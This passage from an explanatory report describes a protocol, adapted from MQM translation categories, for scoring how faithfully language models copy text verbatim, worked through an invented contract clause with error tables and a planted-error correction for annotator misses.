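x = (r − f × n) / (h − f)

For example, annotators might reject 90% of planted errors, 5% of permitted changes and 27 of 200 real differences. The estimated number of errors is then (27 − 10) / 0.85 = 20. The uncorrected count of 27 is too high because most of the differences were harmless and annotators wrongly rejected some of them. The estimate is reliable only if the planted changes are about as easy to judge as the real ones.

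### One contract clause, step by step

Suppose a model has to extract clause 7.2 from this invented contract:

"7.2 Late Payment. The Buyer shall pay each invoice within 30 days of receipt. If the Buyer fails to pay on time, the Seller may suspend deliveries and charge interest at 4% per year. The Seller shall not terminate this Page 12 Agreement without 60 days' written notice."

"Page 12" is a footer that ended up in the middle of a sentence when someone converted the contract from a PDF. The specification has these rules:

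- Copy the whole clause exactly, including its number and heading, and stop before clause 7.3.
- Straight and curly quotation marks and apostrophes are equivalent.
- The model may leave out page footers.
- Numbers, negations, party names, "shall", "may", "and" and "or" are critical.
- Changes in the same sentence are one error if fewer than three unchanged words separate them.
- If several alignments are equally short, use the one with the most identical words.

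The model returns:

"7.2 Late Payment. The Buyer shall pay each invoice within 30 days of receipt. If the Buyer fails to pay promptly, the Seller may suspend deliveries or charge interest at 4% per year. The Seller shall not terminate this Agreement without 60 days’ notice. 7.3 Taxes. All prices exclude sales tax."

The evaluators plant an error in a copy of this output by changing "4% per year" to "4% per month". They choose a word that isn't on the critical list, because the program would otherwise catch the error before the annotators judge it.

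Normalization removes the difference between the straight and curly apostrophes. The program then aligns the words. At the end of the clause, two alignments tie at eight edits. The first treats "written" as an omission and the seven words from clause 7.3 as additions. The second replaces "written" with "notice." and "notice." with "7.3", and counts only six additions. Under the rule about ties, the program chooses the first because it keeps "notice." as a match.

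The program marks the change from "and" to "or" as critical because both words are on the list. A lawyer might argue that "or" still lets the Seller do both, but the list gives up some judgment in exchange for consistency. The annotators judge everything else, perhaps as follows:

| Difference | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "promptly" for "on time" | Major | Minor | Major substitution |
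| "Page 12" missing | Authorized | Authorized | No error |
| "written" missing | Major | Major | Major omission |
| Start of clause 7.3 included | Minor | Minor | Minor addition |
| "month" for "year" (planted) | Critical | Critical | Not counted |

The third person decides that "promptly" is a major error because "on time" refers to the 30-day deadline and "promptly" has no fixed meaning. Both annotators caught the planted error, but the evaluators would need many more planted errors to estimate how often the annotators miss one.

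Without the optional footer, the source has 46 words. The output has 51. The evaluators would report:

| Type | Errors | Words affected | Rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1 | 7 of 51 in the output | 13.7% | 1 minor |
| Omission | 1 | 1 of 46 in the source | 2.2% | 1 major |
| Substitution | 2 | 3 of 46 in the source | 6.5% | 1 critical, 1 major |

The addition affects the most text but does the least harm.

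Separate figures for additions and omissions can also help developers decide what to fix. *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (2026) reports that omissions made up 47.7% of errors by Tesseract, an older text recognition program, but only 11.9% of errors by the AI model Qwen. Invented text made up 15.9% of Qwen's errors. Because these are shares of each system's errors, they don't show which system omitted more text.

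### Which MQM categories remain

The protocol keeps the parts of MQM that describe changes to a text and drops most of those that describe a good translation.

| MQM category | In the adapted protocol |
|---|---|
| Addition | Kept, but redefined as text with no counterpart of its own in the requested passage |
| Omission | Kept |
| Mistranslation, over-translation and under-translation | Merged into substitution |
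| Spelling and punctuation | Dropped as separate types; changes count as additions, omissions or substitutions |
| Untranslated text | Dropped |
| Terminology, style, locale conventions and audience appropriateness | Dropped |
| Source error | Kept, but without a penalty |
| Non-translation | Kept for refusals and unrelated answers |
| Minor, major and critical severity | Kept |

The annotation rules in *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) include a "source error" category, which annotators use to mark mistakes in the source separately. In a verbatim task, an evaluator could use this category to record that a model correctly copied the source's misspelling "recieve".

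The protocol also needs new categories for moved text, requested changes that the model didn't make, and differences that the specification doesn't settle. Evaluators should report the last category separately, because those differences may reflect a badly written request.

According to Freitag and colleagues, MQM's users may add or omit error types, so most of these changes fit the framework. But the adapted protocol also redefines addition, and the license for W3C's 2018 draft requires anyone who changes the draft's content to rename the result, so the protocol probably couldn't be called MQM.
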